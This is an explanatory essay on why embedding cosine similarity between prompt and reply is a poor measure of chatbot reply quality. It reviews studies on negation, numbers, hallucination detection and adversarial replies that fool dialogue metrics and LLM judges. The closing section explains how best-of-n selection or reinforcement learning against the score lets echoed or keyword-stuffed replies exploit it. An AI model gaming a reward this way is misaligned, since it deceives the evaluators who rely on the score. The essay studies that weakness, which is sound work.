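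The same explanation may fit RUBER, where the plain cosine tracked the ratings much better for a Chinese chatbot that wrote its own replies than for one that retrieved existing replies by matching keywords in the prompt. Keyword matching probably removed many off-topic replies before anyone scored them, so the remaining replies mostly differed in subtler ways. Tao and colleagues had nine volunteers rate their satisfaction with each reply as 0, 1 or 2, which is a judgement of overall quality rather than relevance alone. For the chatbot that wrote its own replies, the cosine's correlation with the ratings was 0.38, not far below the volunteers' correlation with each other, which was 0.47. The volunteers' correlation was similar for the other chatbot, at 0.49.

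Tao and colleagues say their trained scorer performs better than the cosine because the cosine mainly captures similarity, and the relation between a remark and a good reply is more complicated than that.

Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz ran the broadest of these tests, on four English datasets with human ratings of relevance. They tried three ways of computing the vectors. The first averages word vectors from fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. The second takes the word vectors computed by BERT, an early language model, and keeps the largest value in each dimension. The third uses the vector that BERT computes to judge whether one sentence follows another. The table gives rank correlations.

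| Dataset | Replies for each conversation | fastText average | BERT, largest values | BERT, next-sentence vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUMOD (film dialogue) | One real, one random | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Topical-Chat | Two human, four from a chatbot | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| DailyDialog | One from a chatbot | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| FED | One from a person or a chatbot | 0.11 | 0.06 | −0.04 |

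Only four of the twelve correlations are significant at the 1% level: 0.13, 0.26, 0.20 and 0.30. Even with a correlation of 0.30, the higher-scored of two replies is the one people rated more relevant only about 60% of the time. The fastText average did best on Topical-Chat, where it beat every earlier metric in the study, including trained ones, but it was useless on DailyDialog. The next-sentence vector showed the opposite pattern. Some of this instability may come from small samples, since the DailyDialog set has 200 replies and the Topical-Chat test set has 180.

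The HUMOD result is the most surprising, because half of the replies come from other conversations, which should have made them easy to score. If raters had placed every real reply above every random one, a metric that only separated the two groups would have had a rank correlation of about 0.87. The three cosines reached 0.13 at most, so they were poor at spotting replies from the wrong conversation. A metric trained on real and mismatched replies reached 0.61, so better performance was possible.

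That failure may not carry over to BGE-M3. None of the three methods used an encoder with contrastive training, and all three took the cosine between each reply and the whole conversation so far, which in HUMOD is two to seven turns long. DailyDialog comes closest to prompt–reply similarity because it is the only one of the four datasets where every conversation has a single turn before the reply. Its three correlations range from −0.02 to 0.30, so the result depends heavily on the encoder.

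All these figures also pool replies to different prompts, so they test both whether the score ranks replies to the same prompt correctly and whether scores are comparable across prompts. The correlation can be low even when the ranking within each prompt is correct. Suppose two replies to one prompt score 0.85 and 0.80, with human ratings of 3 and 2, and two replies to another prompt score 0.55 and 0.50, with ratings of 5 and 4. The score ranks both pairs correctly, yet the rank correlation over all four replies is −0.6, because the prompt with the higher scores has the worse replies. DailyDialog and FED can't be used to test ranking within a prompt, since they have only one rated reply for each conversation. HUMOD and Topical-Chat could be, but Berlot-Attwell and Rudzicz give only the pooled figures.

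### Making replies more similar on purpose

Another way to test the score is to make a chatbot's replies more similar to what its partner has just said, then ask people whether the conversation gets better. See, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *What makes a good conversation?*, did this as part of an experiment with 28 versions of a chatbot. More than 100 crowdworkers evaluated each version by chatting with it for six turns and then rating eight aspects of the conversation, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. The chatbot and the crowdworker made small talk, each playing a person with invented personal details, such as being left-handed.

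Most of the versions varied how often the chatbot repeated itself, how unusual its words were or how many questions it asked. Five varied its similarity to the partner's last turn. At each step the chatbot chose its next word partly by its usual probability and partly by the cosine between that word and the last turn. For a candidate word *v* and a last turn *ℓ*, the new word's contribution to the reply's score was, leaving out the terms that controlled repetition,

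$$\log P(v)+k\cos(\mathbf{v},\boldsymbol{\ell})$$

where *P*(*v*) is the usual probability and *k* is a weight that the researchers set. At a weight of 5, a word with a cosine of 0.6 gains 3 points over a word with a cosine of 0, which has the same effect as making it about 20 times as probable. A negative weight pushes the chatbot away from the topic.

The published example uses the question "Do you go get coffee often".

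| Weight | Reply | Cosine with the question |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | I am a musician. | −0.05 |
| 0 | I do, when I am not playing the piano. | −0.02 |
| 5 | I do, usually at starbucks. | 0.40 |
| 8 | Not usually, especially when you drink latte. | 0.59 |
| 11 | Not often, usually with drinks, espresso, latte, tea, etc. | 0.72 |

The reply about Starbucks is arguably the best, and its cosine similarity is far higher than that of "I am a musician." But the reply about the piano also answers the question, and its similarity is almost as low as the musician reply's. A muddled list of drinks has the highest similarity, 0.72, so choosing the reply with the highest score would select that list.

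The crowdworkers' ratings showed a similar pattern. The averages in the next table correct for how strict each rater was. The cosines come from running each version on a separate set of conversations.

| Weight | Average cosine | Makes sense | Listens | Engaging | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −0.09 | 3.12 | 2.73 | 2.45 | 3.26 |
| 0 | 0.14 | 3.70 | 3.21 | 2.97 | 3.55 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 3.41 | 3.13 | 2.83 | 3.35 |
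| 10 | 0.67 | 3.12 | 2.90 | 2.42 | 2.93 |
| 13 | 0.73 | 2.63 | 2.49 | 2.06 | 2.40 |

No setting did better than leaving similarity unadjusted on any of these four measures. Lowering similarity by pushing replies away from the topic made the conversation worse. Raising it also made the conversation worse, and ratings fell further the more the researchers raised it. In recorded conversations between people, the average cosine was 0.17, close to the unadjusted chatbot's 0.14. Human conversation seems to need only a modest amount of this kind of similarity, which is evidence against the assumption that a higher score is always better.

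Before the experiment, See and colleagues judged 100 examples themselves and preferred a weight of 5, because that version seemed less likely to ignore the user. Crowdworkers, however, gave it 3.41 for making sense, against 3.70 without the adjustment, and rated it no better at listening. The researchers suggest that its use of rarer words was riskier, and that crowdworkers were less tolerant than the researchers of slightly nonsensical replies and more tolerant of bland, unrelated ones. If so, even a more relevant version would have lost marks for other reasons.

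This experiment doesn't show how a modern encoder would do. See and colleagues represented each text as a weighted average of GloVe word vectors, and GloVe gives a word the same vector in every context. A list of drinks therefore comes out close to a question about coffee. BGE-M3 processes the words of a text together, so it may give such a list a lower score.

The method limits what the experiment shows about relevance more than the age of the vectors does. The researchers steered each reply word by word instead of scoring finished replies, and strong steering damaged the language, with fluency falling from 3.55 to 2.40 at the highest weight. People may have disliked the broken sentences rather than the similarity. Among ordinary, well-formed replies, a higher cosine could still go with greater relevance. The experiment is better evidence of what happens when someone tries to maximise the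 score than of how well the score tracks relevance.

Some of the other versions avoid this problem because nobody steered them towards the partner's words. One basic version, which always chose the most probable next word, had an average cosine of 0.185, slightly above the 0.169 for people. Yet it scored lower than people for listening (2.62 against 3.32) and for being engaging (2.24 against 3.04). About 36% of its two-word sequences had already appeared in its earlier turns. Prompt–reply similarity can't detect this repetition, because it compares a reply only with the turn just before it.

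### Similarity and LLM judges in a recent test

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) compared similarity with current language models on the related problem of deciding which remembered facts about a user should affect a chatbot's next answer. If a user asks for the best way into the library, it matters that they use a wheelchair, even though that fact shares hardly any words with the question. The fact that they love libraries is closer in subject but probably makes no difference.

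The researchers took facts about 47 real chatbot users and paired them with 41 prompts, giving 3,969 pairs of a fact and a prompt. Three people decided for each pair whether the fact should affect the answer, and the majority decision served as the standard. To score the automatic methods, Zhang and colleagues used F1, which combines precision, the share of selected facts that really are relevant, with recall, the share of relevant facts that the method finds:

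$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

| Method | F1 against the human majority |
|---|---|
| BM25 keyword search | 0.243 |
| Sentence-embedding similarity | 0.384 |
| Five LLM judges | 0.426 to 0.515 |

Embedding similarity did better than keyword matching but worse than every LLM judge. Each person marked only about 20% of the facts as relevant, so a method that called every fact relevant would have an F1 of about 0.33, not far below embedding similarity's 0.384.

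The LLM judges were not very reliable either. They marked 40% to 60% of the facts as relevant, and more than 60% of their selections were wrong by the human standard. They also agreed with each other more than with people. On Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, pairs of judges averaged 0.597, pairs of people 0.426, and pairs of one judge and one person 0.300. Agreement among several judges would therefore be weak evidence that people would agree with them.

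This test matches facts to prompts rather than replies to prompts, so its figures don't transfer directly. A reply is normally an attempt to answer the prompt, but the facts were written without the prompt in mind, which may make them harder to match by similarity. Still, the decision resembles the difficult part of judging replies, which is recognising when a text on the right subject contributes nothing useful. Two fairly small models that Zhang and colleagues trained on people's decisions reached 0.606 and 0.641, so much of the human judgement was predictable from the text.

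## Why the score cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one

Suppose two replies to the question about Friday closing time are "It shuts at six" and "It shuts at nine". At least one of them is wrong. They have the same subject and form and differ in only one word, so an encoder gives them very similar embeddings. Their scores against the question must therefore be close.

### How far apart the two scores can be

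Let **p** be the question's embedding and **r**₁ and **r**₂ the embeddings of the two replies, all of length 1, and let *c* be the cosine between the replies. The gap between the two scores is the inner product of **p** with the difference between the replies. Since **p** has length 1, the gap can't exceed the length of that difference:

$$|\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{r}_1-\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{r}_2|=|\mathbf{p}\cdot(\mathbf{r}_1-\mathbf{r}_2)|\le\lVert\mathbf{r}_1-\mathbf{r}_2\rVert=\sqrt{2-2c}$$

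If *c* is 0.98, the two scores can differ by at most √0.04 = 0.2. They differ by that much only when the question's vector is parallel to the line between the two replies' vectors, which gives scores of 0.1 and −0.1. A question on the same subject as the replies can't have scores that low. If its two scores average 0.6, they can differ by at most about 0.16.

The gap is usually much smaller than the limit. When the difference between the replies is unrelated to the question, the typical gap for BGE-M3's 1,024-entry embeddings is 0.2 divided by √1,024, or about 0.006.

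Two contradictory texts can have a cosine of 0.98. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example from the encoder SONAR, a long sentence about extra money that "may be available" for research grants. Negating the sentence gives a cosine of 0.98 with the original, higher than the 0.96 from changing the phrase to "may very well be available".

When the scores differ by only 0.006, both replies will pass or both will fail at almost any cut-off. Choosing the better of the two depends only on their order, so even a gap this small would be enough if the true reply always scored higher.

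The score may favor the right answer to some questions. An encoder that has seen many trivia questions with their answers may place "What is the capital of Australia?" slightly closer to "Canberra" than to "Sydney". Because the encoder embeds the question without seeing any reply, the question's embedding would have to lean towards the right answer in advance. That is plausible for facts that appear often in training text, but hardly possible for one library's opening hours. It is unclear how strong this lean is, because most experiments test something else. In many of them, the texts contain enough information to determine which candidate is right, so the encoder needs no outside knowledge. These tests should be easier, but encoders still do badly on them.

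### Negation

*NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) tests encoders on 2,556 pairs of passages that differ in a negation. For example, in one passage cheaper steel replaced nickel in coins except in the United States and Canada, and in its partner this happened there too. For each passage, crowdworkers wrote a question that only that passage answers. An encoder passes a pair if it ranks the right passage first for both questions, so random guessing would pass 25% of pairs. Three people each tried ten pairs and got every one right. None of the encoders that compute one vector per text passed more than 12%.

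These encoders do worse than chance because they tend to rank the same passage first for both questions. The two questions are nearly identical, as are the two passages, so the passage closer to one question is usually closer to the other question too. An encoder that always ranked the same passage first would get half the individual questions right but pass no pairs.

van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the test with newer models. The table shows some of their results.

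| Model | How it reads the texts | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|
| DPR | Separately | 6.5% |
| gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct | Separately | 19.0% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | Separately | 22.6% |
| GritLM-7B | Separately | 39.0% |
| bge-reranker-v2-m3 | Together | 43.5% |
| jina-reranker-v2-base-multilingual | Together | 65.2% |
| o3-mini, told to rank the passages | Together | 77.3% |

GritLM-7B was the only single-vector encoder to beat chance. The test did not include BGE-M3, but it did include a BAAI cross-encoder that failed on more than half of the pairs.

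The passages average more than 110 words, so a negation makes up a smaller part of them than it would of a short chat reply. Encoders do better on single sentences. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested whether encoders rate a sentence as closer to a paraphrase than to its own negation. Eight recent encoders, including two earlier English BGE models, did so 77% of the time on average, against 50% for guessing. But the smaller BGE model scored "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" at 0.96 with its negation and 0.88 with a paraphrase. On a harder test with three candidates, which mixes negations with opposites, the average was 59%, against 33% for guessing.

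*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes the weakness to the fact that encoders learn what a word means from the words around it. "Open" and "closed" both appear near words like "library", "shop" and "door", so they end up with similar representations despite their opposite meanings.

### Numbers and names

In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) give the closest match to the library example. They wrote 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differ only in a number. For the question "Who owns over 15% of the company?", the answers give an investor called Alice a stake of 20% or 5%, so a reader can tell which is right from the texts alone. The encoder's choice is the answer with the higher cosine to the question.

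The 13 encoders chose correctly 54% of the time on average across 18 ways of writing the numbers, compared with 50% for guessing. Encoders built on large language models averaged 56%, and smaller ones of the same general type as BGE-M3 averaged 51%. The best single result was 74%, for numbers such as 0.8. The average for four-digit numbers was exactly 50%.

The encoders also did much better on questions that ask for more than a given amount than on questions that ask for less. A general bias toward larger numbers would produce this pattern. An encoder that always chose the larger number would get every "over" question right and every "under" question wrong, and its overall score of 50% would not show that it never used the question.

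The surrounding words seem to affect the score more than the number does. When Deng and colleagues reduced the questions to the form "Which number is above 200?", most encoders improved. *TabEmbed* (2026) found a similar problem with queries such as "Revenue greater than 500", where the cosine from a Qwen3 encoder was often almost unrelated to whether a value met the condition.

*Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) includes BGE-M3 in a simpler test, which checks whether an encoder places a quantity such as 2 metres closer to 2.5 metres than to 7 metres. BGE-M3 ordered 69.9% of such pairs correctly, against 50% for guessing, and the best of 24 encoders reached 75.4%. Much of the pattern seems to come from spelling. The two encoders that Opitz and Michail examined most closely rated 2.5 metres as more similar to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres. BGE-M3 does capture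 something about size, but the test involves no questions, and doing better than chance on bare quantities doesn't mean that the model can pick the right closing time.

In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) used a language model to make two versions of each of about 83,000 texts. One version keeps the facts but changes the style. The other keeps the wording but changes one fact, for example by replacing magnesium with beryllium, altering a number or swapping cause and effect. In 99.58% of 8,327 test cases, a small encoder scored the version with the false fact as closer to the original than the version with the facts intact.

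That figure exaggerates the problem for chat, because the faithful rewrites were about five times as long as the originals and the altered copies were the same length. The encoder could have been reacting to length and style. The average cosine between a text and its altered copy, 0.992, is more useful. If two replies are that similar, their scores for any question can differ by at most 0.13. Adeola doesn't report results for each type of change, so it is unclear whether a reversed role is harder to detect than a swapped name.

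### Passages without the answer

Sometimes the wrong text doesn't offer an answer. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested search models on questions about facts in Wikipedia articles, such as who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*. One passage contained a sentence naming the publisher, with four unrelated sentences before it and the same four after it. The other repeated the game's title twice and then said that the game had received mixed reviews, without naming the publisher.

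Across 250 such pairs, the eight models preferred the passage with the answer between 0.4% and 8% of the time. Fayyaz and colleagues designed the pairs to combine several weaknesses that they had first measured separately. The models favour short passages, repeated names, exact matches of wording, and passages that mention the subject early. The result is therefore a worst case, and ordinary replies would rarely be so lopsided. (These models score with inner products, and BGE-M3 was not among them.)

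Including the answer does tend to raise a passage's score when everything else is equal. Fayyaz and colleagues also compared passages that were identical except for the opening sentence, which either contained the answer or mentioned only the subject. Most of the models gave higher scores on average to the passage with the answer. For a question about the sister city of Leonessa, in Italy, this means a higher score for a passage that opens by naming the French town of Gonesse than for one that opens by saying where Leonessa is.

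But a wrong town would probably get much the same reward, since the sentence would still be about Leonessa's French twin. In another test, Fayyaz and colleagues added a false answer, a plausible name of the right kind, to the short, repetitive passage. The models scored this passage above the true one every time. They had already done so nearly every time when the short passage contained no answer, so the test can't show how much the false name helped. It does show that any advantage the models gave the true answer was too small to outweigh the other differences between the passages. GPT-4o did worse at answering questions with the false passages than with no passage at all.

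### Similarity as a detector of false answers

Some developers use embeddings to catch hallucinations, which are statements that a language model makes without support. They usually compare a reply with the documents it is supposed to draw on and treat low similarity as a warning. This gives the encoder more information than comparing the reply with the prompt, because the documents contain facts that the prompt usually lacks.

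In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) tested a warning score that combined embedding similarity with two other measures of whether the documents supported the reply. For each of four test sets, Sinha set the threshold to catch about 95% of the unsupported answers, then counted how many sound answers it also flagged.

| Test set | Unsupported answers | Caught | Sound answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
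| Natural Questions | Answers taken from other questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| WikiBio | Errors in biographies by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |
| RAGTruth | Errors by several language models | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| HaluEval | Plausible errors by ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |

The method works perfectly when the false answers belong to other questions, which is the same easy task as spotting an off-topic reply. It fails on fluent errors that stay on the subject. Embedding similarity alone again gave a result of 100% on HaluEval, both with an earlier BGE model and with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. The WikiBio figure is uncertain because 92% of its 238 texts contained errors, leaving only about 20 sound ones to flag.

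When Sinha lowered the target from catching 95% of errors to catching 67%, the method still flagged about 78% of the sound answers on HaluEval. Flagging 67% of all answers at random would have caught as many errors and flagged fewer sound answers. GPT-4o-mini, used as an LLM judge, also caught 67% of the errors but wrongly flagged only 7% of the sound answers, so the errors were detectable.

*Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) reports a similar failure on 5,000 test items. It measures detection by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random hallucinated answer a higher warning score than a random sound one, so guessing gets 0.5. Three detectors based on cosine similarity got 0.41. A classifier trained on labelled examples of a language model's internal activity got 0.86.

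### Would a better encoder help?

Encoders are improving on some of these tests. The best NevIR result for a single-vector encoder rose from under 12% to 39% in two years, and further training on negation raises scores again. But Opitz and Michail found that larger encoders were no better than smaller ones at ordering quantities, and Deng and colleagues found no clear gain from extra training on financial text.

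Training an encoder on one kind of detail can also make it worse at other tasks. Van den Elsen and colleagues trained a single-vector encoder on NevIR until it passed about half of the pairs. Its score on an ordinary search test fell to 0.06, on a scale where 1 means that the right result always comes first. When they stopped training earlier, that score was 0.20, and the NevIR score was only about one point lower. Neither version of the training solves negation in general, because what encoders of this type learned from NevIR did not carry over to another negation test, in which the query itself excludes something.

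Adeola got a similar result. After training on the altered texts, the encoder scored the faithful version higher 29% of the time, up from 0.4% but still below chance. The correlation between its cosines and experts' ratings of a news summary's relevance fell from 0.41 to 0.12, so the training is a poor choice for anyone using the score to measure relevance.

A more promising argument is that existing embeddings already contain the missing details but the cosine fails to show them. Suppose an encoder used one of its 1,024 entries to record whether a text says that something is open or closed, with 0.1 for open and −0.1 for closed. Two replies that differed only in that entry would have a cosine of 0.98, yet anyone who checked the entry could always tell them apart. A linear probe is a simple way to find such details. It learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each entry, then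 adds up the weighted entries.

*When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two ways of reading a vector. The researchers gave three chat models 30 personas, which differed in traits such as expertise and emotion, and recorded the models' internal vectors during 15-turn conversations. They then tried to identify the persona from the vector, either with a linear probe or by finding the most similar vectors by cosine. The table gives AUC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

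| Chat model | Nearest vectors by cosine | Same method, ten chosen directions | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.771 | 0.909 | 0.972 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.556 | 0.661 | 0.733 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.574 | 0.709 | 0.804 |

Using only ten directions that the probe had found useful (middle column) recovered more than half of the gap. Using the ten directions in which the vectors varied most gave slightly worse results than using the whole vector. So the vectors contained information about the persona, but in directions that contribute little to the cosine.

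This study concerns personas rather than truth, and the internals of chat models rather than sentence encoders. The advantage also largely vanished when Sun and colleagues classified the sentiment of single sentences, so it does not hold for cosines in general. Cao's work offers more direct evidence about encoders. A method that learned from just 200 examples to give more weight to the vector entries that respond to negation raised average accuracy on the three-candidate test from 59% to 74%, without changing the encoders. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found much the same in models that match images with text, where adding "not" shifts a text's vector in a fairly consistent direction that the similarity score does not use.

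Other details may be missing from the vector, or at least hard to extract. When Opitz and Michail trained linear probes to order physical quantities, BGE-M3's accuracy on new examples rose only from 68.8% to 70.0%.

Reading both texts together avoids some of this loss. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (Li, Wu and Cui, 2026) tested whether a model could tell if a short statement expressed part of a given Wikipedia sentence. A model trained to judge whether one text follows from another was right 92.8% of the time, while cosine similarity failed at this task. However, the trained model checked the statement only against the sentence, so it would have accepted a false statement if the sentence contained the same error.

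### Facts that neither text contains

A better encoder or probe cannot supply a fact that is missing from both the texts and the model. Suppose visitors to libraries in two different towns ask, "When does the library close on Fridays?" One library closes at six and the other at nine. The question has the same embedding in both towns, so "It shuts at six" gets the same score in both, and so does "It shuts at nine". Whichever reply scores higher is wrong in one of the towns.

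If replies that say "six" score higher, the score will be right as often as libraries close at six. If 70% do, an encoder that has learned this pattern will be right 70% of the time, which might look like knowledge in a test. But for every library that closes at nine, it will give the wrong answer, "six", a higher score than the correct one.

Naming the library in the question helps only if the encoder learned that library's hours in training. Even then, the encoder's weights don't change after training, so if the library starts closing at five next month, the old answer will still get the same score. The same limit applies to a cross-encoder or an LLM judge that is given only the question and the reply. Each would also need the current opening hours, or a reference answer from someone who has checked them.

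## Bad replies that score high

If an encoder processes prompts and replies in the same way, a reply that copies the prompt gets the maximum cosine similarity of 1, because both texts have the same embedding. For example, if someone asks "When does the library close on Fridays?" and gets the same question back, the reply is useless, but no real answer can score higher. This applies to BGE-M3, which treats prompts and replies alike. It also applies to the model's multi-vector score, because every token in the prompt has an exact match in the copy.

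The assumption that a higher score is always better therefore fails at the top of the scale. It probably fails some way below the top too, since a reply at 0.95 has nearly the same embedding as the question, while a good answer adds something and usually ends up further away. Somewhere between "It shuts at six" and the echo, a rising score stops being good news. The number itself doesn't show where, and the point may differ from prompt to prompt. (A few prompts do deserve an echo, such as "Good morning".)

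Some encoders need an instruction or label in front of the prompt that the reply doesn't get. With E5, for instance, "query:" goes before a question and "passage:" before a text that might answer it. A reply that copies the question then has a different embedding from the question, so it scores below 1 and a real answer could score higher. The two texts still share every word except the label, so how often a real answer does score higher has to be measured for each encoder. Ordinary contrastive training doesn't help much, because the wrong candidates are usually other passages. Unless developers add copies of the queries, the loss never penalises a high score for a copy.

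Rejecting replies that repeat the prompt's wording would catch a plain echo but not a reworded one. In *SMCLM* (2025), a study of automatic paraphrasing, copied questions score 100 out of 100 for similarity to the original, and GPT-4o-mini's rewordings score 83.4. On a second measure, which combines similarity with a penalty for shared wording, copies score 0 and GPT-4o-mini's rewordings score 87.4. That result is right for paraphrasing, but in a conversation, the reply "At what time do the library's doors shut on a Friday?" would score well on both measures without telling the visitor when the library closes.

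### Partial echoes

Many people restate a question before they answer it: "When does the library close on Fridays? It shuts at six." To estimate the effect on the score, suppose that the embedding of the whole reply points halfway between the embeddings of its two sentences. If the second sentence has a cosine of *x* with the question, the reply scores

$$\frac{1+x}{\sqrt{2+2x}}=\sqrt{\frac{1+x}{2}}$$

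If a reply's embedding were a simple average of its sentence embeddings, restating the question first would raise an answer's score from 0.6 to 0.89. It would also raise the score of an irrelevant remark about lunch from 0.2 to 0.77, which is higher than the plain answer's 0.6. The gap between the answer and the remark would shrink from 0.4 to 0.12. BGE-M3 does not simply average sentences, so its real values will differ. H2O Eval Studio's relevancy score is easier to inflate this way because it counts only the best-matching sentence, so a single sentence that repeats the question can give the whole reply a 1.

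Stacking keywords is a cruder method. "Library Friday closing time, library closing hours" contains no answer, but almost every word matches the question. See and colleagues got a similar list, of drinks, when they pushed a chatbot's replies towards a question about coffee. Fayyaz and colleagues measured the effect of repetition in search models with 250 questions, such as where the congressman James Paul Maher was born. Each question had two passages, both containing the sentence with the answer and two further sentences. The further sentences named the subject (Maher, in this example) again in only one of the passages. The models tended to score that passage higher, although it answered the question no better. Repetition had a smaller effect than brevity, exact wording or an early mention of the subject, but a short reply that opens with the prompt's own words benefits from all of these.

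A reply can also answer a different question on the same topic, as in "The library opens at nine on Fridays." Kyurkchiev, Iliev and colleagues wrote 25 test cases of roughly this kind for *Comparative Analysis of Performance and Semantic Accuracy in Text Embedding Architectures* (2026). Each has a query, a match that expresses the same need in other words, and a "lexical trap" that reuses the query's words for something else. For "Laptop battery drains too fast", the match is "Power issues and short accumulator life", and the trap is a question about where to dispose of an old laptop battery.

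The best two of nine encoders, E5 and MPNet, each scored the match above the trap in 12 of the 25 cases, about what guessing would achieve. Two earlier BGE models did so in 8 and 9 cases, and the worst encoder in 2. Kyurkchiev and colleagues credit E5's result to its "query:" and "passage:" labels, but MPNet did equally well without labels, and they did not test E5 without its labels. They also averaged the token vectors for every encoder, whereas BGE models are designed to use the CLS marker's vector, so the BGE results may be too low. The matches are designed to avoid the query's vocabulary, which makes the test harder than most conversations.

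A reply can also raise its similarity score by mentioning the expected answer without answering the question. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) tested eight search models, including E5 and Qwen3-Embedding, on passages that differed only in the answer they named. Passages tended to score higher when the model rated their answer as more likely, even if they stated the wrong relation. So a question's embedding does lean towards well-known answers, but a reply to "What is the capital of Australia?" could benefit from this just by saying that Canberra has a large lake.

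### Attacks on dialogue metrics

Researchers have deliberately written such replies to test dialogue metrics. Most of the metrics they tested are trained models, so the failure rates do not transfer directly to plain cosine similarity.

For *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (2020), Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues had annotators write five irrelevant replies to each of 11,429 conversations, using words borrowed from the conversation. For example, when a speaker boasts of doing 30 push-ups a minute, one irrelevant reply is "Push up the window and look out for a minute". Two other people checked each reply.

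Sai and colleagues then tested whether metrics trained on real replies and random replies from other conversations could tell relevant replies from irrelevant ones. Guessing would be right half the time. The metrics included RUBER, the trained scorer that Tao and colleagues had compared with the plain cosine, and DEB, a version of BERT that Sai and colleagues trained on 727 million Reddit exchanges.

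| Metric | Accuracy with random irrelevant replies | Accuracy with word-sharing irrelevant replies |
|---|---|---|
| BERT+DNN | 74.7% | 60.1% |
| RUBER | 78.2% | 65.0% |
| RUBER-Large | 82.4% | 68.9% |
| DEB | 88.3% | 66.8% |
| DEB, also trained on word-sharing replies | 88.7% | 92.7% |

The study measures embedding similarity only between a reply and reference answers, but its likely explanation for the drop is still relevant to prompt–reply similarity. A metric that has only had to identify replies from other conversations can do so by topic alone, and these replies appear to be on topic. BGE-M3 may perform somewhat better because its training included hard negatives. The remedy in the last row is harder to apply to cosine similarity, where only the encoder can be trained.

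Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe (2025), in *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems*, used a wider range of attacks. They made 20 bad replies for each of 160 conversations by four methods:

- putting a speaker tag such as "teacher:" in front of the human reply
- using a fixed reply such as "I don't know, what do you think?"
- breaking the grammar, for example by shuffling the words
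- repeating the previous turn, either alone or before the human reply (or, in conversations about supplied facts, repeating a fact).

The tests covered UniEval, a model trained to answer yes-or-no questions about a reply, and several LLM judges. The "direct" judges give a whole-number rating, while the "weighted" ones average the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model assigns it. The table shows how often an attack succeeded against the human reply in everyday conversations from DailyDialog.

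| Metric | Speaker tag | Fixed reply | Broken grammar | Repeated context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniEval | 7% | 6% | 3% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5, weighted | 1% | 4% | 3% | 39% |
| GPT-4o, direct | 27% | 2% | 5% | 6% |
| GPT-4o, weighted | 3% | 3% | 1% | 5% |

UniEval resists most of the attacks but usually fails when a reply repeats the context. But on longer, fact-based conversations from Topical-Chat, it failed on repeated context only 4% of the time. Vasselli and colleagues suggest that longer replies make repetition easier to detect. UniEval's training data also came from Topical-Chat, which may have helped.

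Agreement with human ratings did not predict these weaknesses. The direct GPT-4o judge had a slightly higher rank correlation with people's overall ratings than the weighted one (0.56 against 0.53), yet speaker tags fooled it nine times as often. Vasselli and colleagues attribute this to frequent ties between whole-number ratings. A metric can therefore do well on ordinary replies and still have a serious flaw that they seldom reveal.

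A reply that repeats the previous turn always scores higher on prompt–reply similarity than the human reply, unless the human reply is also a copy. The effect of broken grammar depends on the encoder. Shuffling a reply's words doesn't change the score if the embedding is a plain average of fixed word vectors, but it might lower the score with BGE-M3, which takes word order into account. There is no clear reason to expect a speaker tag to raise or lower the score much.

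A fixed reply has a limit that follows from geometry. Let **m** be the average of many prompts' embeddings, each of length 1. A fixed reply **r** has an average score of **r**·**m**, which can't exceed the length of **m**. The square of that length is the average cosine between prompts:

$$\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{m}\le\lVert\mathbf{m}\rVert=\sqrt{\text{average cosine between prompts}}$$

If pairs of prompts have an average cosine of 0.36, no fixed reply can average more than 0.6 with the prompts. If the average is 0.75, which is plausible for an encoder like E5, the limit is 0.87. There may be no actual sentence that comes close to the limit, but encoders that give unrelated texts high scores leave more room for an all-purpose reply to score well.

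### Observing a score and optimising it

Echoes have little effect on the average score of past conversations if chatbots rarely produce them. If one reply in 1,000 is an echo that scores 1 and all the others score 0.6, the echoes raise the average by only 0.0004.

The same flaw matters much more once someone uses the score to choose replies. If a developer generates 1,000 replies to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, there is a 63% chance that at least one is an echo, and an echo will win. Training has a similar effect. In reinforcement learning, a model generates replies, a formula gives each one a reward, and training makes high-reward replies more likely. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If *P*₀(*r*) is the original probability of a reply, *s*(*r*) its score and β the weight of the penalty, the best trade-off between reward and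 penalty is

$$P(r)\propto P_0(r)\,e^{s(r)/\beta}$$

In the example, the share of echoes rises from 0.1% to about 5% with a β of 0.1, and to about 75% with a β of 0.05. A smaller β weakens the penalty, which gives the model more freedom both to improve and to exploit the reward.

People can also write to raise their score. If a company paid support staff by how similar their replies were, on average, to customers' messages, staff would have a reason to open every reply by restating the problem. Test-takers could likewise restate the exam question.

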